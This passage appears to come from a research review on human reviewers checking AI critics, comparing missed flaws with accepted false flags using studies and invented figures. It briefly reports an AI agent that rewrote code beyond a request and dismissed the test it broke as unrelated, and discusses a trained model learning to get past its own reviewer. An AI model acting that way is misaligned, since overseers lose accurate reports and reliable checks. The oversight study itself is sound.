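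In principle, commission should be the easier error to avoid, because a false flag gives the reviewer one place to look and one claim to check. In the simulator, training reduced only this error (Section 2). But reviewers can get the check wrong, and they have several reasons to skip it.

### Why false flags survive

Reviewers may accept a false flaw because they don't know enough to check it. In *EduPanel*, a study of an AI judge that scores teaching videos, the narrator of a biology video said that DNA is copied in prophase I, a stage of cell division, when it is actually copied earlier. The AI judge correctly reported the mistake. All twelve experts who had rated the video without the AI had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one of them mentioned lacking the knowledge to judge it. If the AI had been wrong about the biology, the same experts would have had little chance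 of noticing, because they could not have checked its claim by watching the video again.

Taking longer over the check doesn't always help either. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers who spent more time checking emissions figures accepted fewer wrong values but also rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that people who look for long enough may start to see errors that aren't there, or may object to be on the safe side. The workers chose their own pace, though, so perhaps those who were unsure took longer.

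A false flag can also be as detailed as a true one. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, gave the systems only the text of each paper. Some of them still wrote confident, specific criticisms of figures they had never seen. A reviewer can check the figure, but one who treats detail as a sign of reliability may not, because the comment reads as if its writer had studied the figure. Evidence and reasoning also did not protect the fact-checkers in Section 4 from an AI system's mistaken verdicts.

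Some reviewers will already half-suspect a flaw when the critic flags it, and will take the flag as confirmation. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists made this kind of mistake when they treated their own information and an AI system's prediction as statistically independent. Suppose a reviewer starts from even odds that a flaw is real, and that either their own suspicion or the critic's flag would alone raise the probability to 75% (the figures are invented). If the two are independent, together they raise the odds to 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%. But if both come from the same rule of thumb, such as "functions should close their files", the flag adds nothing and the probability should stay at 75%.

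Asking a second AI critic may not help much with this, since it may make the same mistakes as the first. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a comparison of human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals, in which the AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than the human reviews did.

Finally, rejecting a flag can take more work than accepting it. Reviewers working with CriticGPT had to delete a comment to reject it. Extra typing made workers in the emissions experiment less willing to disagree with an AI (Section 5). Those workers disagreed by reporting an error, whereas a reviewer disagrees with a critic by denying one, so the same reluctance would produce commission errors. A reviewer may also worry about overruling a warning that turns out to be right.

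Checking a critic's comments takes more work when there are many of them. In the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, one of ChatGPT's reviews listed 14 issues in a 164-line program in which the researchers had planted one. Two of the researchers and a professional developer had reviewed the original program for quality, but nobody established how many of the 14 issues were false. Checking takes time even if every comment is correct. Developers who received the complete and accurate review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, while those who wrote their reviews from scratch spent 12. The difference was not statistically significant.

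### Teachers and a harsh AI grade

Criticism may also be persuasive because finding fault looks like careful reading. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) offer this explanation for a result about harsh grades.

The researchers asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to grade one piece of student work each, on a scale from 0 to 10. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong, so the fair grade was easy to work out. Every teacher also saw a suggested grade of 5. Some teachers graded work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. The others graded work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system. They then measured the gap between the teacher's grade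 and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

| Suggested grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues describe the gap as 22% larger under the AI label than under the "colleague" label. That figure is the effect after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties (0.30), divided by the average gap under the "colleague" label. The raw averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. Either way, the label changed the average grade by a fraction of a point.

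The label made no measurable difference to lenient grades. The interval for that estimate is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but when the researchers analysed both groups together, the label's effect differed between them.

Calling the grader an AI made the teachers more willing to leave a harsh grade in place. But this doesn't mean that people accept too much criticism more readily than too much praise, because the teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the suggestion was lenient, whoever they thought had made it. They may have disliked giving a student 2 out of 10.

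Megalokonomou's proposed explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence but don't give a lenient AI the same credit. The evidence comes from the teachers' ratings of the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities, which they gave after grading the work. Goulas and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades and perceived responsibility for 47%, so the two must overlap, since they add up to more than 100%. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because something else could have influenced both the grades and the ratings. A teacher who had just left a low grade in place might also have rated the grader highly to justify that decision.

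The average ratings are a more serious problem for the explanation. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when the grade was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the mediation analysis, where the AI label is supposed to raise perceived ability. The difference was smaller for harsh grades than for lenient ones, but this seems to be because teachers thought less of a harsh colleague, while their ratings of the AI did not change with its harshness. So teachers may have been quick to overrule a colleague who seemed unfair but not reacted the same way to an AI. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou herself remarks that the teachers' distrust of AI didn't make them more vigilant.

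The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. These comparisons are less certain than the main result because the estimates for some of the groups overlap.

The AI in this experiment gave a score without a written critique, so teachers had no specific claim to check. They could only grade the work again, which the checklist made simple, so lack of knowledge was not the main reason they left the harsh grade alone. A written flag might be easier to reject because it makes a definite claim, or harder because it gives a reason. The experiment also had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it measures how much the AI label added to the error, but not how much error the suggestion itself caused.

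### Experts and planted scores

The AI judge in *EduPanel* gave reasons as well as scores, so it was closer to a critic. It scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts rated the videos alone, then saw the AI's score and rationale for each quality, recorded how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own rating. The researcher had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points. The researcher warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that some errors were planted.

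| AI score shown to the experts | Number of scores | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, too high (over-praise) | 9 | 51% |
| Planted, too low (over-criticism) | 17 | 40% |
| Correct | 80 | 10% |

*EduPanel* calls over-praise a "false positive" and over-criticism a "false negative", whereas in flaw detection a false positive is a report of a flaw that isn't there. The paper's finding that experts caught 51% of false positives is therefore about over-praise, not false flags. The closest figure for false flags is the 40% for over-criticism.

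The experts disputed wrong scores much more often than correct ones, so they weren't accepting the AI's output blindly. Counting disagreement with a planted score as a hit, they had an overall hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The formulas from Section 3 then give a discrimination of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. A criterion that far above zero means the experts wanted a good deal of evidence before disagreeing with the AI.

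The experts did not necessarily endorse the other 60% of the over-critical scores. Only a 1 or 2 on a five-point scale counted as disagreement, so the 60% includes people who chose the middle. The experts also rarely moved their own ratings toward the planted scores. They revised 21% of their 312 ratings on planted items, and 17% of those revisions, about 11 ratings or 3.5% of the total, moved toward the planted score. Those 11 include both over-praise and over-criticism.

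The study design may partly explain this low figure, because the experts had already committed to a rating (Section 3). They changed only 17% of their ratings even where the AI was right.

The sample is also too small to show that over-criticism is harder to catch than over-praise. With only nine over-praised items, one unusually obvious example could account for much of the 11-point difference. The experts also caught larger errors more often (29% of planted scores off by two points, 41% off by three, and 55% off by four), so a few more large errors in one group would have made that group's errors seem easier to catch.

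Two other choices probably made the planted errors easier to catch than real false flags would be. The researcher excluded any error that an expert could not verify from the video, which removed cases like the one about DNA. The paper also describes replacing the scores but doesn't mention rewriting the rationales. If the original rationales stayed in place, an expert could have noticed that a low score came with a favourable explanation, whereas a critic's false flag normally comes with an explanation that supports it.

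### When reviewers stop believing the critic

Reviewers can also become too skeptical. After catching a critic raising several false flags, they may start to discount its true ones, as people do with alarms (Section 2).

Discounting reduces commission errors, but whether it improves the ratings depends on the critic's precision and on which flags the reviewer discounts. Imagine a trusting reviewer who accepts 90% of true flags and 60% of false ones. A second reviewer has become wary of every flag and accepts half as many of each, 45% and 30%. A third is wary only of flags that look doubtful, and accepts 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. For every 100 flags, they make these mistakes (all the figures are invented):

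| Reviewer | Critic with 60% precision | Critic with 20% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 6 true flags rejected + 24 false flags accepted = 30 | 2 + 48 = 50 |
| Wary of every flag | 33 + 12 = 45 | 11 + 24 = 35 |
| Wary of doubtful flags | 12 + 8 = 20 | 4 + 16 = 20 |

With the better critic, general wariness prevents 12 commission errors, but the wary reviewer also rejects 27 true flags that the trusting reviewer would have accepted. With the worse critic, it prevents 24 commission errors, and the wary reviewer rejects only 9 such flags. In this example, general wariness prevents more errors than it causes only if the critic's precision is below 40%. If missing a real flaw does three times as much harm as accepting a false one, wariness reduces total harm only if precision is below about 18%.

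Some AI critics have been inaccurate enough to deserve distrust. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a 2025 test on 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had confirmed. At most 6.1% of any model's flags, or about one in 16, matched a confirmed error. Some of the other flags may have identified real errors that nobody had confirmed, and the models are now old.

However, a critic can make many mistakes and still be worth reading. In the comparison on Nature-family papers, GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were correct less often than human ones, but its reviews scored higher than the top-rated human reviews on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported (60.0% against 48.2%). A scientist who stopped reading after a few false criticisms would have missed the useful ones.

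People who discount an AI's output can lose the benefit of having it. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and on average having the predictions did not improve their performance. This result does not show that earlier false alarms had made them wary.

There is little direct evidence that false flags cause reviewers of AI outputs to discount true ones. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it did better than humans. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, workers who began with three wrong AI values (Section 5) later rejected slightly more correct ones than other workers did, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers either arrived with firm opinions about AI or judged each value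 afresh. Some may also have failed to notice that the first three values were wrong.

That last possibility matters for critics because a false flag makes reviewers wary only if they recognise it as false. Clumsy false flags are the easiest to recognise, so they reduce reviewers' trust in the critic the most, including their trust in its true flags. A persuasive false flag doesn't reduce that trust, because the reviewer accepts it and believes the critic found a real flaw.

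## Which error dominates as critics improve?

Neither error will necessarily dominate as critics improve. A better critic misses fewer real flaws and raises fewer false flags, so reviewers have fewer chances to make either error. But reviewers who come to trust it may search less when it flags nothing, as Section 5 described, and check its flags less carefully. The balance also depends on how readily the critic flags things, which its developer can change without making it better at telling flaws from sound work. Nobody seems to have measured both errors in the same reviewers while their critic improved, so invented numbers are the easiest way to see how these effects combine.

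### Three invented critics

Imagine a batch with F flawed answers, each containing one flaw, and K sound answers. The critic flags a share r of the real flaws (its recall) and raises a false flag on a share f of the sound answers. As in Section 3, m is the share of unflagged flaws that reviewers miss, and a is the share of false flags that they accept. Then

omission errors = F × (1 − r) × m

commission errors = K × f × a

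Here are three critics for a batch with 400 flawed answers and 600 sound ones:

| | Weak critic | Better critic | Free-flagging critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, r | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Sound answers with a false flag, f | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Unflagged flaws that reviewers miss, m | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| False flags that reviewers accept, a | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| **Omission errors** | 120 | 36 | 18 |
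| **Commission errors** | 54 | 18 | 60 |
| Total | 174 | 54 | 78 |

Replacing the weak critic with the better one cuts omission errors by 70% and commission errors by two-thirds, but reviewers become worse at catching the critic's mistakes. The share of unflagged flaws they find falls from 40% to 10%, and the share of false flags they reject falls from 70% to 40%. Someone who looked only at the final ratings would correctly see a large improvement, while someone who measured only m and a would correctly see reviewers catching a smaller share of the critic's mistakes.

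The better critic and the free-flagging critic could be the same AI model at two settings, as CriticGPT flagged more or less depending on its length bonus (Section 4). Moving from the cautious setting to the freer one halves the omission errors and more than triples the commission errors. Omission errors go from being twice as common as commission errors to less than a third as common.

The more common error can also change while the critic stays the same. If the model that writes the answers improves until only 50 of the 1,000 are flawed, the better critic's figures give 4.5 omission errors and 28.5 commission errors, because there are fewer flaws to miss and more sound answers to criticise. The critic's precision would fall from 92% to 49%, so reviewers might become warier and accept fewer false flags, but omission would become the more common error again only if they accepted fewer than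 one in ten.

Total errors can rise when the critic improves. A critic slightly better than the weak one on both measures might have a recall of 60% and falsely flag 25% of sound answers. If reviewers respond by missing 90% of the unflagged flaws and accepting 40% of the false flags, they make 144 omission errors and 60 commission errors, for a total of 204, compared with 174 with the weak critic.

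This has a limit, because m and a can't exceed 100%. With the weak critic, reviewers passed 120 of the 400 flaws, or 30%. Any critic with a recall above 70% therefore leads to fewer omission errors, even if reviewers stop searching altogether. Reviewers also marked down 9% of the sound answers, so a critic that raises false flags on fewer than 9% of them can't cause more commission errors. Small improvements are therefore riskier than large ones, if reviewers relax by the same amount after both.

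### What the reviewer still adds

With a good enough critic, a developer may wonder whether to keep the reviewer at all. Without one, every unflagged flaw passes and every false flag lowers a rating, so m and a are both 100%:

| | Weak critic | Better critic | Free-flagging critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with the critic alone | 380 | 70 | 140 |
| Errors with a reviewer | 174 | 54 | 78 |
| Errors the reviewer prevents | 206 | 16 | 62 |
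| True flags the reviewer sees | 200 | 360 | 380 |

With the better critic, the reviewer prevents 16 errors, of which 12 are false flags and 4 are missed flaws. With the free-flagging critic, the reviewer prevents 62 errors, of which 60 are false flags. Contractors working with CriticGPT showed a similar pattern (Section 4).

These figures assume that reviewers accept every true flag. If reviewers using the better critic reject 16 of its 360 true flags, or 4.4%, they cancel the benefit of having reviewers. If they reject 10%, they let through another 36 flawed answers, as many as they let through because of omission errors. Reviewers using the weak critic would do slightly more good than harm even if they rejected every true flag.

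People can easily reject a true flag. Maja Trębacz, who helped build OpenAI's code reviewer, said in a talk that she at first thought one of its comments on her own code was wrong, and found that it was right only after looking into it for an hour. A reviewer with fifty comments to get through would probably have given up sooner.

This isn't a strong case for removing the reviewer, because the table counts every error equally, and the four flaws that only the reviewer finds could be the most serious in the batch. The critic could also fail in a new way without warning.

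### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats m as a measure of vigilance, but m also depends on which flaws the critic leaves unflagged. Suppose that 40 of the 200 flaws the weak critic doesn't flag are very subtle, and that reviewers miss 36 of these (90%) and 84 of the other 160. They then miss 120 of the 200, or 60%, as in the first table. If the better critic flags the 160 easier flaws and leaves only the subtle ones, m rises to 90% even though reviewers search as hard as before. Only a comparison group without a critic (Section 3) would show that they hadn't relaxed.

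Real answers also contain several flaws of different severity, and the critic may report false flaws in flawed answers as well as sound ones. The calculation leaves out false alarms that reviewers raise themselves and criticisms they accept only in part.

### How accurate are AI reviewers of scientific papers?

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison mentioned in Section 6, which used Nature-family papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. Each AI reviewer could read the paper, its supplementary files and its code, and make up to five criticisms.

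| Reviewer | Criticisms that scientists judged correct |
|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% |

About one AI criticism in six was therefore incorrect or too unclear to judge. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms each, so if the incorrect or unclear ones were spread at random, about half of the reviews contained at least one.

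A reader could easily reject some of these by rereading the paper. One criticism from Claude Opus 4.5 was that a paper on air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper's methods described the correction in detail, with an equation. Scientists made 37 comments about mistakes of this kind.

They complained more often, in 54 comments, that an AI reviewer didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but the expert explained that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep them internally and aren't expected to publish them. A reviewer from another field could confirm the omission and accept the flag. The false flag about the open file in Section 1 also described the code correctly. Scientists often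 judged such criticisms too harsh rather than false, so a reviewer might lower a rating too much without strictly making a commission error.

When two scientists judged the same criticism, they disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct, almost as often as scientists judged an AI criticism to be incorrect. The percentages above are therefore rough, and any estimate of how often reviewers accept false flags is even rougher.

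How much the AI reviewers missed is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of a paper's flaws. Kim and colleagues instead checked how many of the human reviewers' criticisms the AI reviewers also made. One AI reviewer made 27% of them, and three together made 46%. Human reviewers of the same paper also mostly notice different things, and a second human reviewer made only 26% of the first one's criticisms.

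The AI reviewers did much better at finding the right part of the paper. Three of them together commented on 83% of the sections, figures or claims that the humans had criticised, but they often raised a different problem. If attention to one problem makes people less likely to notice another nearby, a possibility raised in Section 5, they could still miss the problem a human reviewer found even when an AI reviewer comments on the right part.

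Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark, PeerReview Bench, on which an AI judge scores newer AI reviewers. A criticism counts toward precision if it is correct, significant and well supported. Recall is the share of equally good human criticisms that the AI reviewer also made. A few of the results show how differently two AI reviewers can behave:

| AI reviewer | Precision | Recall | Criticisms per paper |
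|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at most 5 criticisms | 93.8% | 26.6% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4, at most 15 criticisms | 95.5% | 42.3% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, at most 5 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, at most 5 | 53.4% | 37.7% | 4.2 |

With at most five criticisms allowed, GPT-5.4 made about 0.2 per paper that fell short of the standard, while Gemini 3.0 Pro made about 2. But Gemini 3.0 Pro also made more of the good criticisms that humans had made, so switching between the models would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Allowing GPT-5.4 more criticisms raised its recall without lowering its precision, so the limit had kept it from making some good criticisms.

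The AI judge may be too generous, however. It gave GPT-5.2 a precision of 89%, whereas scientists applying the same standard in the original study gave it 60% (Section 6). The two sets of papers differ slightly, but that is unlikely to explain the 29-point gap. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the two figures are only about three points apart, so the judge seems to be more generous to some models' criticisms than to others'.

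### The AAAI-26 pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a real-world trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, which gave each of 22,977 submitted papers one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI system examined each paper in five stages, drafted a review, criticised its own draft and revised it.

To measure recall, the study used one AI model to insert 783 errors into published papers, one at a time, and another to judge whether the system's review identified each error. The system caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It caught 76% of errors affecting a paper's correctness, such as mathematical errors, but only 45% of errors in claims about significance. AI critics may spot errors planted by an AI model more easily than natural ones, so recall on natural errors could be lower.

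The five-stage system also lost some errors after finding them. The stage that checked significance caught 82 of the 154 errors of that type, but the final review included only 69. A reader of the final review could not have known that an earlier stage had found more.

Biswas and colleagues give no precision figure, but they surveyed participants. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but 0.22 points worse for containing technical errors and 0.38 points worse for overemphasising minor issues. Of the committee members who responded, 49% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

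Only 14% of respondents said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. If that is accurate, few respondents lowered their judgment of the paper because of a false flag. The figure is weaker evidence about omission errors, because someone who searches less after reading an AI review may not notice any change in their opinion. People also chose whether to answer the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

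AAAI's system caught 64% of planted errors, and about half of the AI reviews of Nature-family papers probably contained an incorrect criticism. In the batch of 400 flawed and 600 sound answers, a critic with both of these rates would leave 144 flaws unflagged and falsely flag 300 sound answers. Commission errors would be more common unless reviewers accepted false flags less than half as often as they missed unflagged flaws. If reviewers behaved like the students in the prescribing experiment (Section 3), they would make about 112 omission errors and 193 commission errors. The inputs come from different systems and tasks, so this shows only that commission errors could easily outnumber omission errors with a critic of this kind.

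### Code reviewers that say less

Companies that build AI code reviewers have often chosen fewer flags. Trębacz and colleagues write that they accepted "modestly reduced recall" in the reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected value is positive:

value of a flag = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

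Suppose checking a flag takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 20, and catching the bug saves an hour (the figures are invented). The flag is worth showing if it is at least 37.5% likely to be correct. If catching the bug would save ten hours, 5% is enough. A critic that follows this rule should flag severe problems even when it is quite unsure.

The formula applies to each flag separately, so it leaves out the effect of a developer not checking the code because the critic withheld a flag. The reviewer comments on only 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. In the talk, Trębacz said that developers were already starting to rely on a clean review to decide that code was safe. Her team tracks bugs that escape review, and she did not think the problem was large yet.

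Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 both caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole codebase and run code. Further training for code review improved the results again. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that experienced engineers rated the trained model's comments as less likely to be incorrect or unimportant, but it still advises developers to keep their human reviewers.

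A critic that reports fewer flaws can also look less capable than it is. *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide from the model's developer, Anthropic, warns that the model finds more bugs than earlier models but may report fewer if a prompt tells it to be conservative. It may investigate the code just as thoroughly and find a bug, but leave it out because it rates the bug below the requested standard. Precision then rises while measured recall falls. A developer who doesn't know about the instruction may assume that the model found nothing when it reports nothing.

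Anthropic's code review product runs several AI agents that look for bugs and then check one another's findings to remove false positives. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using the product. Anthropic doesn't report what share of bugs the product finds.

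The 1% probably underestimates false flags, because it includes only those that an engineer recognised and bothered to mark, not those that persuaded the engineer. Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs.

Another company's figures are far lower. CodeRabbit sells AI code review and tests new models on about 100 known bugs from open-source projects. CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026) compares that model, at a high-effort setting, with the mix of models that the company was already using:

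| | Known bugs caught | Comments that matched a known bug |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 39.3% |
| Existing mix of models | 61.1% | 35.2% |

Both columns count only confident comments that developers could act on. A comment about a different but real bug counts as a failure, so the second column understates precision. Anthropic's 1% probably makes precision look too high. These differences in definition probably explain much of the gap between 39% and 99%.

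If each caught bug had one matching comment, Claude Opus 5 left about six more bugs unflagged than the existing mix and made about 27 fewer comments that matched no known bug. If reviewers miss 90% of unflagged bugs, the six extra bugs add about five omission errors. If half of the unmatched comments are false and reviewers accept half of those, having 27 fewer removes about seven commission errors. Under these assumptions, the two critics would cause a similar total number of errors but different proportions of omission and commission errors.

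CodeRabbit also found that Claude Opus 5 made about four times as many minor comments as the existing mix, so it didn't make fewer comments overall. Across all comments, 28.6% of Claude Opus 5's matched a known bug, compared with 32.8% of the existing mix's. Its weaker areas included logic errors and race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the timing of events. People often find these hard to spot too, so reviewers may be unlikely to catch the ones the model misses.

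In a separate test, CodeRabbit found that GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of known bugs, but only 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping. The company thinks the newest models are dividing into those that catch more bugs and those that are right more often. If so, the next upgrade to a critic might reduce either error while increasing the other.

### Which error does more harm in training?

So far every error has counted the same. If an omission error does c times as much harm as a commission error, the better critic in the first table does 36c + 18 units of harm and the free-flagging critic does 18c + 60. The free-flagging critic therefore does less harm if c is above about 2.3. To choose between them, a developer needs a rough estimate of how much harm each error does.

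When people's ratings train a model, the simplest case is one in which the errors strike at random. Say that an answer earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. Sound answers then earn on average 1 minus the share that reviewers mark down, and flawed answers earn the share that reviewers pass:

advantage of sound answers = 1 − share of sound answers marked down − share of flawed answers passed

The advantage is 1 − 0.03 − 0.09, or 0.88, for the better critic, 0.855 for the free-flagging critic, and 0.61 for the weak critic. Equal increases in either error rate reduce the advantage by the same amount. As long as the advantage stays above zero, training still favours sound answers, although it may need more ratings when the advantage is smaller.

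As Section 1 noted, errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are sound, 30% have a flaw that the critic always flags, and 10% have a flaw that it never flags. Sound answers pass 97% of the time. The first kind of flaw passes 10% of the time, because reviewers sometimes reject true flags, and the second passes 90% of the time. As a crude stand-in for training, multiply each share by its pass rate and scale the results back up to 100%:

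| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 60% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| Flaw that the critic always flags | 30% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| Flaw that the critic never flags | 10% | 12.8% | 12.5% |
| Critic's recall | 75% | 25% | 4% |

Training has removed most of the flaws in the model's outputs, but the critic misses nearly all of those that remain. Its recall has dropped from 75% to 4%, although the critic itself hasn't changed. A developer who still relied on a test of the critic from before training would badly overestimate its recall.

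The unseen flaw becomes slightly more common at first because the other kind of flaw disappears, and then it declines very slowly. If reviewers never noticed it, answers with the flaw would always pass, while 3% of sound answers would be wrongly marked down. That difference is enough for training to favour the flawed answers, so the flaw would keep spreading. Commission errors can therefore help spread a flaw that omission errors let through.

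Commission errors can also follow a pattern. A critic might always raise a false flag about one of several correct ways to check that a file is inside "/safedir". If reviewers accept that flag 60% of the time, answers using this method pass 40% of the time. If half the answers start with this method and half with one that always passes, the flagged method's share would fall to 29% after one round and 14% after two. This does little harm, because the other method is just as good.

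The false flag about the open file is worse, because the critic would flag every correct answer and the model would learn to close the file (Section 1). The harm from a repeated false flag therefore depends on whether the model has another good answer to give. The resulting mistake may be easier to discover, though, because a function that returns a closed file fails the first time someone uses it, while the faulty prefix test could go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

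Trębacz and colleagues make different choices for training and for helping people. They tune the automated checks used in training to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes the checks oversensitive. The checks can also use extra information about the task, which reduces guesswork about what the user wanted. Accepting oversensitive checks makes sense if rewarding a flaw in training does more harm than penalising a sound answer. Automated checks also don't tire of false alarms, as people can.

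But automated checks also have no human to dismiss false flags. If a developer used the free-flagging critic's verdicts directly in training, commission errors would double from 60 to 120, while omission errors would rise only from 18 to 20. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against such a check may learn overly cautious or stylised ways of writing code. They therefore train the developer-facing reviewer as a separate task.

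Criticism of sound work can also do damage outside training. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, describes a system in which one AI agent reviewed code and another acted on its comments, with no human reviewer. The reviewing agent raised issues about 8 of 15 pieces of code that had already passed all their tests. Six of the comments asked for more tests, and the other two concerned real issues or possible edge cases. After the second agent responded, one of the 15 no longer passed.

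A flag on sound work can cause harm even if it is true, when whoever acts on it changes more than was requested. In one case Imbue describes, a weaker agent acted on a reasonable comment that some code for converting colours needed tests. It added the tests, but it also rewrote the rounding, broke an existing test and dismissed the failure as unrelated. In Imbue's trials, showing the weaker agent the full comments instead of a summary raised the average number of lines it changed from 19 to 46.

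### When the critic shares the model's blind spots

A critic's average recall overstates its usefulness in training if it tends to miss the particular flaws that the model being trained produces. This is a plausible risk when the critic and that model come from the same AI model, as they do in OpenAI's system. A model that doesn't detect the fault in a path check may write the faulty check and then, as the critic, approve it.

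Trębacz and colleagues compared how well the reviewer recovered known issues in human-written and Codex-written code. It consistently recovered more in the human-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation. Codex's code may have been harder to review, so this doesn't prove that the reviewer shares Codex's blind spots. The test also can't detect the worst blind spots. All the known issues came from comments by an earlier AI reviewer that people had confirmed, so the test excludes any that both the AI and the people missed.

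Trębacz and colleagues also watch for signs that the model is learning to get past its own reviewer. Developers change the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's pull requests and 53% of its comments on human ones. The researchers take these similar rates as a sign that oversight hasn't weakened much, though they acknowledge that the two sets of code differ. A more basic problem is that the rates cover only the comments the reviewer made. A flaw that Codex writes and then misses in review produces no comment, so it can't lower either rate.

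Using a critic from another company might help, but probably less than it seems. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers from different companies made the same criticism of the same thing in 21% of comparisons between their comments, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. AI reviewers also seem to miss many of the same things. If each AI reviewer makes 27% of the human reviewers' criticisms, and their misses are independent, three together should make about 61%, but they made 46%. Some of the shortfall may be because some criticisms are hard for any reviewer to think of, and the limit of five criticisms per reviewer makes the comparison less certain.

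Even a moderate overlap would add many omission errors. Suppose the better critic catches 90% of flaws in general but only 75% of the flaws of the model in training. If reviewers still miss 90% of the flaws it doesn't flag, the batch contains 90 omission errors instead of 36. That is five times the 18 commission errors.

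## What reduces each error, and what does it do to the other?

Showing reviewers evidence instead of a verdict has the best experimental support of any remedy. It helps them when the aid is right without misleading them when it is wrong. Remedies for omission errors must keep people searching where the critic flags nothing, and the evidence for those remedies is less direct. Several popular measures only make people more suspicious of an aid, so people reject more of its good advice along with the bad. A remedy can also reduce only one of the errors. For example, lessons reduced commission errors but not omission errors in simulator crews (Section 2).

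### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker and asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict as its confidence.

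The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers then gave separate groups, of about 72 people each, different parts of the AI's work. These are the main results for the 280 uncertain sentences:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
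|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of that, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 43% (derived) |
| All of that, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | about 46% (derived) |
| Two opposed AI arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

The derived figures come from the paper's regression. For example, when the AI was wrong, reasoning and verdicts multiplied the odds of a correct rating by about 0.46, which lowers the probability from 61.5% to about 43%.

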